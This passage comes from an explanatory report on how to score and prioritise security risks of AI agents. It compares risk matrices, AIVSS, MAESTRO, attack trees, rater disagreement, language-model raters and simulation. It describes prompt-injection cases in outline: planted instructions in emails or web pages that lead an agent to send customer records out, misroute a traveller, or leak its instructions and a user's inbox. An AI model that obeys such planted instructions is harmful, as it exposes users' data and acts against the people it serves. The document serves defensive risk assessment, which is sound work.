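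The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind these experiments, reports in a leaflet that coloured cells made people favour actions that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to do this. Such readers would tend to choose the control that saves $1,980 and moves the risk to another colour over the one that saves $57,420 and does not. The group recommends avoiding colour when the aim is to inform.

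### The healthcare scores

Nagaraja and Bahsi multiply likelihood by impact in their goal-driven assessment of a healthcare assistant. They describe each level of impact in terms of patients. A 1 means no clinical harm, a 3 means recoverable harm to one patient, and a 5 means life-threatening harm or failure of the whole system. They publish scores for four risks, all involving interference with medical procedures:

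| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication recommendations | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's data affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Adding the levels instead of multiplying them, or renumbering them, would leave the risks in the same order, because each risk is at least as high on both scales as the one below it. The likelihood and impact levels also show no sign of the negative correlation that concerned Cox. Only the distances between the scores are arbitrary, so a hospital should not infer that misdiagnosis is a little more than twice as serious as mixing up two patients' data.

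The scale could mislead if the hospital extended the list. A harm that is almost certain but only inconveniences users would score 5 × 1 = 5, the same as a life-threatening failure that required insider access or rare conditions (1 × 5 = 5). A minor, easily reversed problem with a likelihood of 3 would score 3 × 2 = 6 and outrank the threat to life. The finer scale also does not make the ranking less dependent on how the levels are numbered. In a five-by-five matrix, 100 of the 300 pairs of cells (a third) pair a more likely harm with a more severe one, compared with a quarter in MATRA.

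### AIVSS and MAESTRO

As Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced in March, OWASP has published a scoring system for the security risks of AI agents. AIVSS starts from the CVSS score of a software flaw, on a scale up to 10, and adds an uplift for the agent's powers:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

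The ten factors include autonomy, access to tools, memory and the ability to modify itself. Each scores 0 if absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if full. The threat multiplier is 1 for a flaw that attackers already exploit, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if nobody has reported an exploit. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker instructs an agent to infect a company's internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4 and the factors add up to 9, so the uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52 and the final score is 9.9.

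OWASP rightly warns users not to average the scores or rank them by decimals within a severity band, because the distances between scores have no fixed meaning. The distances between input values have no fixed meaning either. Suppose two agents share a flaw with a CVSS score of 5 and a threat multiplier of 0.97. The first has two full factors and scores 6.0, and the second has five partial factors and scores 6.2. If a partial factor counted as 0.3 instead of 0.5, the second agent would score 5.7 and rank below the first.

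The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP sets a lower limit because it argues that agents behave too unpredictably for any mitigation to remove the risk completely, and it describes 0.67 as provisional. This argument is more convincing for a text filter than for removing a tool. Because the factor multiplies the whole score, strong mitigation reduces even the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, which is medium severity.

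MAESTRO's *Risk Scoring Methodology*, a guide to modelling threats to AI agents, avoids multiplication at first. The assessor looks up the risk level in a table:

| Likelihood | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity | Critical severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |
| Likely | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |
| Possible | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
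| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | High |

In the table, an unlikely threat of critical severity is a high risk, while a very likely threat of low severity is a medium one. A symmetrical product cannot make this distinction, and MATRA gives the corresponding corners of its matrix the same score.

MAESTRO uses multiplication to account for mitigations. The assessor numbers the four risk levels 1 to 4 and multiplies by 1 minus the implementation status, which is 0 for no mitigation, 0.5 for a partial one and 1 for a full one. A critical risk scores 2 with a partial mitigation and 0 with a full one. This removes MATRA's floor, but a score of 0 is a strong claim because a fully installed filter may still miss attacks. The guide tells assessors to count a control with partial coverage as partial, and acknowledges that some risk may remain at a score of 0. It also defines likelihood as the chance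 of exploitation "given current controls", so an assessor who follows both instructions counts an existing control twice, once in the likelihood and again in the implementation status.

The schemes treat the best possible control very differently. The table starts from the worst score in each scheme and applies the strongest reduction in likelihood, or the strongest mitigation, that the scheme allows:

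| Scheme | Worst score | With the strongest control | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATRA | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Nagaraja and Bahsi | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| AIVSS | 10 | 6.7 | 67% |
| MAESTRO | 4 | 0 | 0% |

These percentages come from the scales, not from measurements of controls. An organisation comparing a MATRA score with an AIVSS score would partly be comparing two conventions about what a control can achieve.

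### Why impact enters once, at the root

Rating each attack step for impact, instead of only the root, would distort the result at AND nodes. In the customer data theft, the agent does little damage just by obeying the instruction, so an assessor might rate that step high on likelihood and low on impact, for a score of 3. Sending the records out rates high on both and scores 9. The min rule would give the root a 3, even though both steps are likely to succeed and together cause a major loss.

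Counting impact at the leaves and again at the root would also weight it twice. A harm with high likelihood and low impact scores 3 × 1 = 3, and one with low likelihood and moderate impact scores 1 × 2 = 2. Multiplying by impact a second time changes the scores to 3 and 4, which reverses their order. An assessor who used AIVSS or full CVSS scores as likelihood ratings for the leaves could easily make this mistake, because both already include impact.

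A single impact rating at the root loses nothing if every route leads to the same harm. For any positive impact I:

max(p × I, q × I) = I × max(p, q)

The equation fails if the routes do different amounts of damage. An attacker might steal one customer's record through a link and the whole database by email. If the link is the more likely route, combining its likelihood with the impact of losing the whole database overstates the risk. The assessor should draw a separate tree for each harm.

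The published score of 6 for corrupted booking records has a similar mismatch. It multiplies the moderate likelihood of an accident by the high impact of a deliberate attack, because each scenario keeps its highest impact rating. With the owner's moderate impact rating for accidents, the score would be 4, and the read-only account would reduce it to 2 instead of 3. A separate tree for deliberate corruption would multiply the high impact by the likelihood of an attack.

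## Uncertain ratings and numerical alternatives

All the scores so far are based on ratings taken as given, but two assessors may rate the same step differently. The min–max rule can pass that difference on to the root, cancel it, or make it more likely to affect the root's score.

### How far people agree

Words for probability mean different things to different people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews more than fifty years of studies in which people translated such words into numbers. People interpret "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" similarly enough for these terms to be used in standard scales. "Possible" has the widest spread of any common term; some people place it near zero and others near 50%. Negative wording makes the translations less precise.

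*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools the averages from several studies:

| Expression | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Very likely | 85.3% |
| Quite likely | 71.7% |
| Somewhat unlikely | 31.0% |
| Quite unlikely | 24.5% |
| Unlikely | 19.8% |
| Very unlikely | 11.6% |

On NIST's 100-point scale, low ends at 20 and moderate begins at 21. An assessor who considers a step "unlikely" would therefore call it low, and one who considers it "quite unlikely" would call it moderate, although they mean nearly the same thing. The averages in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* also hide how much individuals differ. MATRA attaches no numbers to its likelihood levels, so its assessors have even less to keep their ratings consistent.

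CVSS defines its terms much more tightly, but its users still disagree about how to apply them. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 users to score common types of flaw from written descriptions. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% chose "network" as the attack vector and 30% chose "local". For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat triggered by a malicious document, about 60% chose "local" and 40% chose "network".

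A disagreement of this kind would matter in the healthcare trees that Nagaraja and Bahsi score with CVSS. Changing only the attack vector of their easiest attacks from network to local reduces exploitability from 3.89 to 2.52 and the final score from 7.5 (high) to 6.2 (medium).

People also rate the same flaw differently at different times. Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 had a different level. Of these, 27 were higher and 24 lower, so the changes look like noise rather than a shift in opinion.

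Years of experience with CVSS did not affect how well participants scored vulnerabilities. Participants did better if they consulted the official documents during an assessment or answered more questions about them correctly. All the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation. For an attack tree, this suggests writing down worked examples of each rating level before looking for more senior assessors.

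Published rules don't stop an assessor from deciding on a score first and then choosing inputs that produce it. One participant told Wunder and colleagues about arbitrarily choosing "physical" as the attack vector to force a low score. An assessor using MATRA could do the same by adjusting the skill requirement until the lookup tables gave the expected answer.

### Language models as raters

Language models can rate hundreds of steps cheaply, but their errors have patterns that affect a tree's scores. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had six models assign CVSS metrics to more than 31,000 published flaws from their descriptions alone. The best model, GPT-5, chose the right value about 79% of the time, compared with 57% for always choosing the most common value. A complete CVSS rating needs eight values, so if GPT-5's errors were independent, it would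 get all eight right for only about 15% of flaws.

The models also tended to make mistakes on the same flaws. All six misjudged the effect on availability for the same 28.7% of flaws. If their errors had been independent, all six would have been wrong on only about 0.4%, given their individual error rates. GPT-5 was wrong on 32%, so the other five models were also wrong on most of the flaws it misjudged. A trained combination of all six raised average accuracy by only one percentage point, to 79.5%. When an owner asks several models to rate a step, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the rating is correct than it may seem.

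In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) looked at the direction of the errors by giving eight models 240 reports from a platform that pays researchers for finding flaws. They compared the models' severity levels with those the vendors had agreed to. The best combination of model and prompt was right 49.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for always answering "medium".

Every combination overestimated the score of at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Feng and colleagues explain that a high score needs only one plausible way to do harm, while a low score needs evidence that nothing worse is possible. Reports rarely contain that evidence, and the models assumed the worst case when it was missing.

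Most of these models are old, but a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5, made a similar mistake in a small follow-up. A report described a website that let users change an account's email address without a password. The model reasoned that an attacker could then take over the account, which the report had not claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the same report separated the writer's observations from the writer's fears, the model scored the flaw 4.2. The correct score is disputed, and two published scores for this flaw are 3.5 and 8.1.

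Models can also rate risks too low. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), senior human specialists consistently gave higher ratings than five models did on 18 questions about security risks. An owner should therefore check a model's ratings against a few steps with known results before correcting for an assumed bias.

Software should calculate ratings from the metrics a model chooses. This makes each rating consistent with its metrics, but the metrics can still be wrong. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), a model's written severity label matched its own written score only 37% of the time. Deriving the label from the model's chosen metrics raised label accuracy from 20.8% to 43.5%, but calculating the score from those metrics increased its average error from 1.58 to 2.08 points.

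### How the tree passes errors on

Suppose an objective has ten routes, all truly low, and each has an independent 10% chance of being rated too high. The chance that all ten ratings are right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Because the max rule keeps the highest rating, the objective is rated too high 65% of the time. Ratings that are too low tend not to affect the result. If all ten routes were truly high, the assessor would have to underrate every one to lower the objective's rating.

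The min rule instead tends to make the result too low. If an attack needs two steps that should both be rated high, and each independently has a 10% chance of being rated too low, the result is too low 19% of the time.

MATRA's trees use both the min and max rules, so the direction of the error depends on the number of routes. In the next table, an attack has two objectives and every route is truly moderate. Each rating independently has a 10% chance of being one level too high and a 10% chance of being one level too low.

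| Routes under each objective | One objective too high | Root too high | Root too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 27% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 41% | 17% | Below 0.01% |
| 10 | 65% | 42% | Below 0.01% |

A more thorough analyst, who lists more routes, is therefore more likely to report too high a score, even without making more mistakes per route. This error comes from the ratings and is separate from the gap between min–max and a true probability, which remains even when every rating is right.

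The calculation also applies to a low score that an owner wants to rely on. When every way out of the booking platform is closed, the data theft scores 3 because all four have a low rating. If each rating has an independent 10% chance of being too low, there is a 34% chance that the score should be higher.

If an assessor's errors are shared, so that all ten low routes are misjudged together 10% of the time, the objective's rating is too high 10% of the time, compared with 65% when the errors are independent. But a second assessor or language model with the same biases will confirm the mistake.

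### Moving one rating at a time

A sensitivity check shows which ratings need more work. For each leaf, the assessor recalculates the root with that leaf's rating one level higher and then one level lower, keeping the other leaves unchanged.

In the small tree for the booking platform, the support email is rated high, the web page moderate, emailing the records out low, and the image address moderate. The root is rated moderate.

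| Leaf | Root if the leaf moves up | Root if the leaf moves down |
|---|---|---|
| Support email (high) | Already at the top | Moderate |
| Web page (moderate) | Moderate | Moderate |
| Records leave by email (low) | Moderate | Already at the bottom |
| Records leave by image address (moderate) | **High** | **Low** |

Only the rating for the image address affects the result, so assessors don't need to agree about the web page. An hour spent testing whether Telegram really fetches the image could change the result.

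The same check is less reassuring when applied to Van hamme and colleagues' three scenarios. Here the model error and the change to the database each count as one step, and for the two attacks the check covers the steps under the second objective.

| Scenario | Score | Single changes that raise it | Single changes that lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft, default | 9 | None possible | None |
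| Data theft, every way out closed | 3 | Any of the four ways out, to 6 | None |
| Outage, default | 9 | None possible | None |
| Outage, query limits on | 3 | Any of the three query steps, to 6 | None |
| Accidental corruption, default | 6 | Model error, to 9 | Model error, to 3 |
| Accidental corruption, read-only account | 3 | Change to the database, to 6 | None |

The two default scores of 9 would fall only if several steps were rated wrongly together. The default score for accidental corruption is less certain, because changing the model error's rating alone would raise or lower it. The low scores after controls are fragile, because one wrong rating can double them, so an owner with limited time for testing should spend it on the closed routes.

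Changing leaf ratings one at a time misses errors in an input that many leaves share. The main example in MATRA is the attacker's capability. If the malicious customer has moderate capability instead of low, the likelihood of every closed way out that takes moderate skill rises to moderate at once, and the data theft score after controls rises from 3 to 6. The check should also vary the impact rating, because lowering it from high to moderate always reduces the score by a third.

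### Ranges and fuzzy numbers

Assessors who can't agree on a step's rating can calculate the root's rating twice, once with every step at its lowest plausible rating and once with every step at its highest. The two results bound the root's rating, because raising a step's rating never lowers the root's under the min–max rule.

Suppose the assessors' ratings of the web page in the small tree range from low to high. Both passes give a moderate rating at the root, so the disagreement doesn't affect the result. If they disagree about the image address instead, the root rating ranges from low to high, and the owner can conclude that the existing evidence isn't enough to rank the attack.

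A range doesn't show how likely each of its ends is. A root with one doubtful route can have the same range, low to moderate, as a root with four, although the root with four is more likely to be moderate.

Fuzzy numbers show how plausible each value in a range is. The assessor gives a lowest value, a best estimate and a highest value. Grades rise from 0 at the lowest and highest values to 1 at the best estimate. To combine two fuzzy numbers, the assessor takes the range of values with at least a given grade from each, combines the ends of the two ranges, and repeats this for every grade. In an invented example, a planted instruction works between 20% and 80% of the time, with a best estimate of 50%. A manipulated agent gets the records out between 30% and 60% of the time, with a best estimate of 40%.

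| Grade | Instruction works | Records get out | Both, multiplied | Both, min rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 35–65% | 35–50% | 12–33% | 35–50% |
| 0 | 20–80% | 30–60% | 6–48% | 20–60% |

The last two columns differ by a factor of two at the best estimate, so fuzzy inputs do not determine which rule to use. The grades are also hard to test. A grade of 0.5 doesn't mean that the value falls in that range half the time, so no number of trials could show that the assessor chose the grade badly. For most attack trees, a plain range is nearly as useful and takes less explaining.

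### Simulating probabilities

A Monte Carlo simulation replaces each rating with a probability distribution. The computer draws a value for every step, calculates the root's value, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how often the root's value falls within a given range.

Suppose a planted instruction works between 20% and 60% of the time, and a manipulated agent gets the records out between 20% and 60% of the time. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a range of 4% to 36% for the probability of theft. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two estimates are independent, the average probability of theft is 16%, and there is only about a 3% chance that it exceeds 30%.

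That last figure assumes that the two estimates are independent. If one optimistic assessor made both, so that they are too low or too high together, about 13% of the draws exceed 30%. A simulation can include such correlations, but someone has to specify them.

Numerical estimates help when the owner has to decide whether to pay for a control. Suppose the theft would cost $200,000, and a control costing $10,000 a year would halve the chance that the instruction works. If the chances are annual, the control prevents an average of $16,000 in losses a year. It pays for itself whenever the chance of theft without it is above 10%, which happens in about 80% of the independent draws. The control lowers the average chance from 16% to 8%, but both are low on NIST's scale, so the levels would show no benefit.

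### ATAG: multiplying along attack paths

Gandhi and colleagues use numbers differently in ATAG, their method for applications made of several agents. ATAG builds on MulVAL, an older program that works out every attack that follows from a list of facts about a system and rules about what an attacker can do. In one example, a trip planner has three agents. An attacker gets a link into the first agent's request, the second agent reads hidden instructions on the linked page, and the third sends the traveller to a dangerous address.

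One of the two kinds of score ATAG calculates is an agent's risk, which is its number of connections to other agents multiplied by the attack success rate against its model. The number of connections stands in for impact, so a well-connected agent that only sorts messages could score higher than an agent that makes payments but has only one connection.

To score an attack path, ATAG multiplies the scores of everything a step requires, and takes the highest result where several rules lead to the same goal. If the three attacks on the trip planner worked 60%, 50% and 80% of the time, ATAG would give the path 0.24, while the min rule would give it 0.5. ATAG's score is the chance that the most likely path succeeds if the steps are independent, or if each rate already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

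If each risk score already included impact, multiplying the scores along a path would count impact again at every step. ATAG mostly avoids this because its path calculation takes only the success rate from each vulnerability. However, each rule also has its own score, which ATAG reads from a file and Gandhi and colleagues do not define. If that score reflected severity, with 2 for a moderate step, three moderate steps would multiply the path's result by 8.

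The calculation counts some early steps more than once. The second example is an email assistant that leaks messages from the user's inbox. The rule for the leak requires the first prompt injection and two intermediate goals that also depend on that injection. Tracing the rules back to the start puts the injection in the product four times and the malicious email fetch twice. If each of the six distinct steps works 80% of the time, the product is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Counting each step once gives 0.8⁶, or 26%. This repetition would not change the result under the min rule.

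Leaving impact out of the path also has a drawback. In the same example, the rule for leaking the inbox requires the attacker to leak the assistant's instructions first, so the inbox leak can never score higher than the instruction leak, even though it does far more harm. An owner who used ATAG to rank fixes would need to multiply each final goal's score by that goal's impact, once.

Gandhi and colleagues do not report path scores for either example, so their results show that the program can find the attacks but not whether it ranks them well. The supporting database had 44 records, drawn from three papers and the team's own tests. In a larger application, success rates for the exact models and tools would often be missing.

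### A quantitative model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

The most ambitious numerical alternative covers whole classes of attack rather than one system. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate how much harm criminals and states would do with help from AI. They model nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments, and express each as a yearly loss:

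expected loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

As a hypothetical example, if 100 attackers each made 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeeded, and each success caused $50,000 of damage, the total harm would be $1 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 20%, the total would roughly double, since 1.2⁴ is 2.07.

Murray and colleagues considered but rejected attack trees. A tree describes one network, which cannot represent all the networks criminals attack, and data on such specific steps are scarce. A tree would also need more expert estimates than anyone could collect. Instead, they divide each attack into at most 14 broad stages from a public catalogue, such as gaining access and moving through the network. Experts estimate each stage's chance of success given that the previous one succeeded, and the model multiplies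 these probabilities. Where a stage has alternatives, the calculation depends on whether the attacker can try them all or only one.

#### The experts and the simulated experts

Researchers ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, discuss their reasons and estimate again, for one scenario: ransomware against small companies. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The scenario had ten factors, each with five levels of AI capability, so a full set required 50 estimates. The process can take weeks or months.

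The other eight scenarios relied on five simulated experts, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted with different professional backgrounds. One human expert checked their estimates for implausible values. Each run of the simulation drew all its values from a single expert, which keeps an optimistic expert's estimates together.

In the ransomware scenario, where a direct comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. After multiplication, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts' estimates also varied less, which could reflect agreement or simply the use of five copies of one model.

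*Scalable Delphi* (2026) found a gap in the other direction on one question. It asked panels of language models for the chance that an attacker would develop working malware with help from an AI that could solve a given security task. For the task with the largest disagreement, the models estimated 51–61%, while two human panels estimated 30–39%. The human experts had noticed that the task's difficulty measure was inflated, which may explain part of the gap.

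The human estimates in Murray and colleagues' study had faults as well. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for attackers without AI, and another gave the same value for every level of AI capability. Some experts widened their ranges when they were far from the group's view, and others hardly widened theirs.

#### Results

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI, and the increase was largest for phishing. Harm rose further in every case when Murray and colleagues assumed an AI that could solve all the tasks in their two benchmarks. The cause of the increase varied across the scenarios, with AI sometimes adding attackers, sometimes raising their success rate and sometimes raising the damage.

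Expected harm was lower with AI in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that the tools of the time might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the drop came from the shape of their estimates. The figures for attackers without AI had long tails of rare, very large values, while the simulated experts often gave narrower, more even ranges. Removing the tail lowers the average, so expected harm could fall even where none of them believed that attackers had become weaker.

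Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Their estimates also leave out improvements in defence and describe AI systems that are now more than a year old. Comparing factors within a scenario is more useful, because an error that affects all the estimates equally partly cancels out.

### Matching the method to the decision

Numbers make disagreements easier to find. Two experts who both say "moderate" may not realize that one means 25% and the other means 75%. Murray and colleagues give this as a main reason for publishing figures they don't fully trust. MATRA's separate rating for each step provides some of the same benefit, since a reviewer can see which step is in dispute.

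A precise result can hide invented inputs. If the owner of the booking platform made up the 20–60% ranges, the 80% chance that the control pays for itself is made up too. The break-even point is more reliable because it depends only on the costs and the assumed effect of the control. The owner can then ask whether the chance of theft is above 10%, which is easier than estimating the chance itself. A few hundred test emails might be enough to answer that question.

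Levels and the min–max rule are usually enough for the owner of one small deployment who wants to know what to fix first, if they also run the sensitivity check. The check takes minutes and needs no new data. For example, switching off an unused tool that can send data out takes almost no effort, so no estimate of its benefit could change the decision.

Using ranges is worth the extra scoring pass when assessors disagree or when an owner is about to accept a low score. If the range includes a level the owner would not accept, testing the attack step that produces that level is better than averaging the assessors' opinions.

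Simulation is justified when controls are expensive, when several controls compete for one budget, or when an insurer or regulator needs losses expressed in dollars. It also requires at least some measured success rates, a stated period, and an estimate of which steps tend to fail together. A hospital deciding whether to pay clinicians to approve every important action is considering an expensive control, and it could collect the data that simulation requires. ATAG's automatic search suits applications in which agents pass work to one another along too many paths for a person to draw, but its scores need the corrections for repeated steps and for impact before they can be used to set priorities.

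A model like Murray and colleagues' is for questions about a whole sector, such as which kind of attack AI is likely to increase most or where a new benchmark would reduce uncertainty. The booking platform's developer cannot use it to decide whether to turn on the sandbox, because it has no factors for the developer's mailbox, database or tools.
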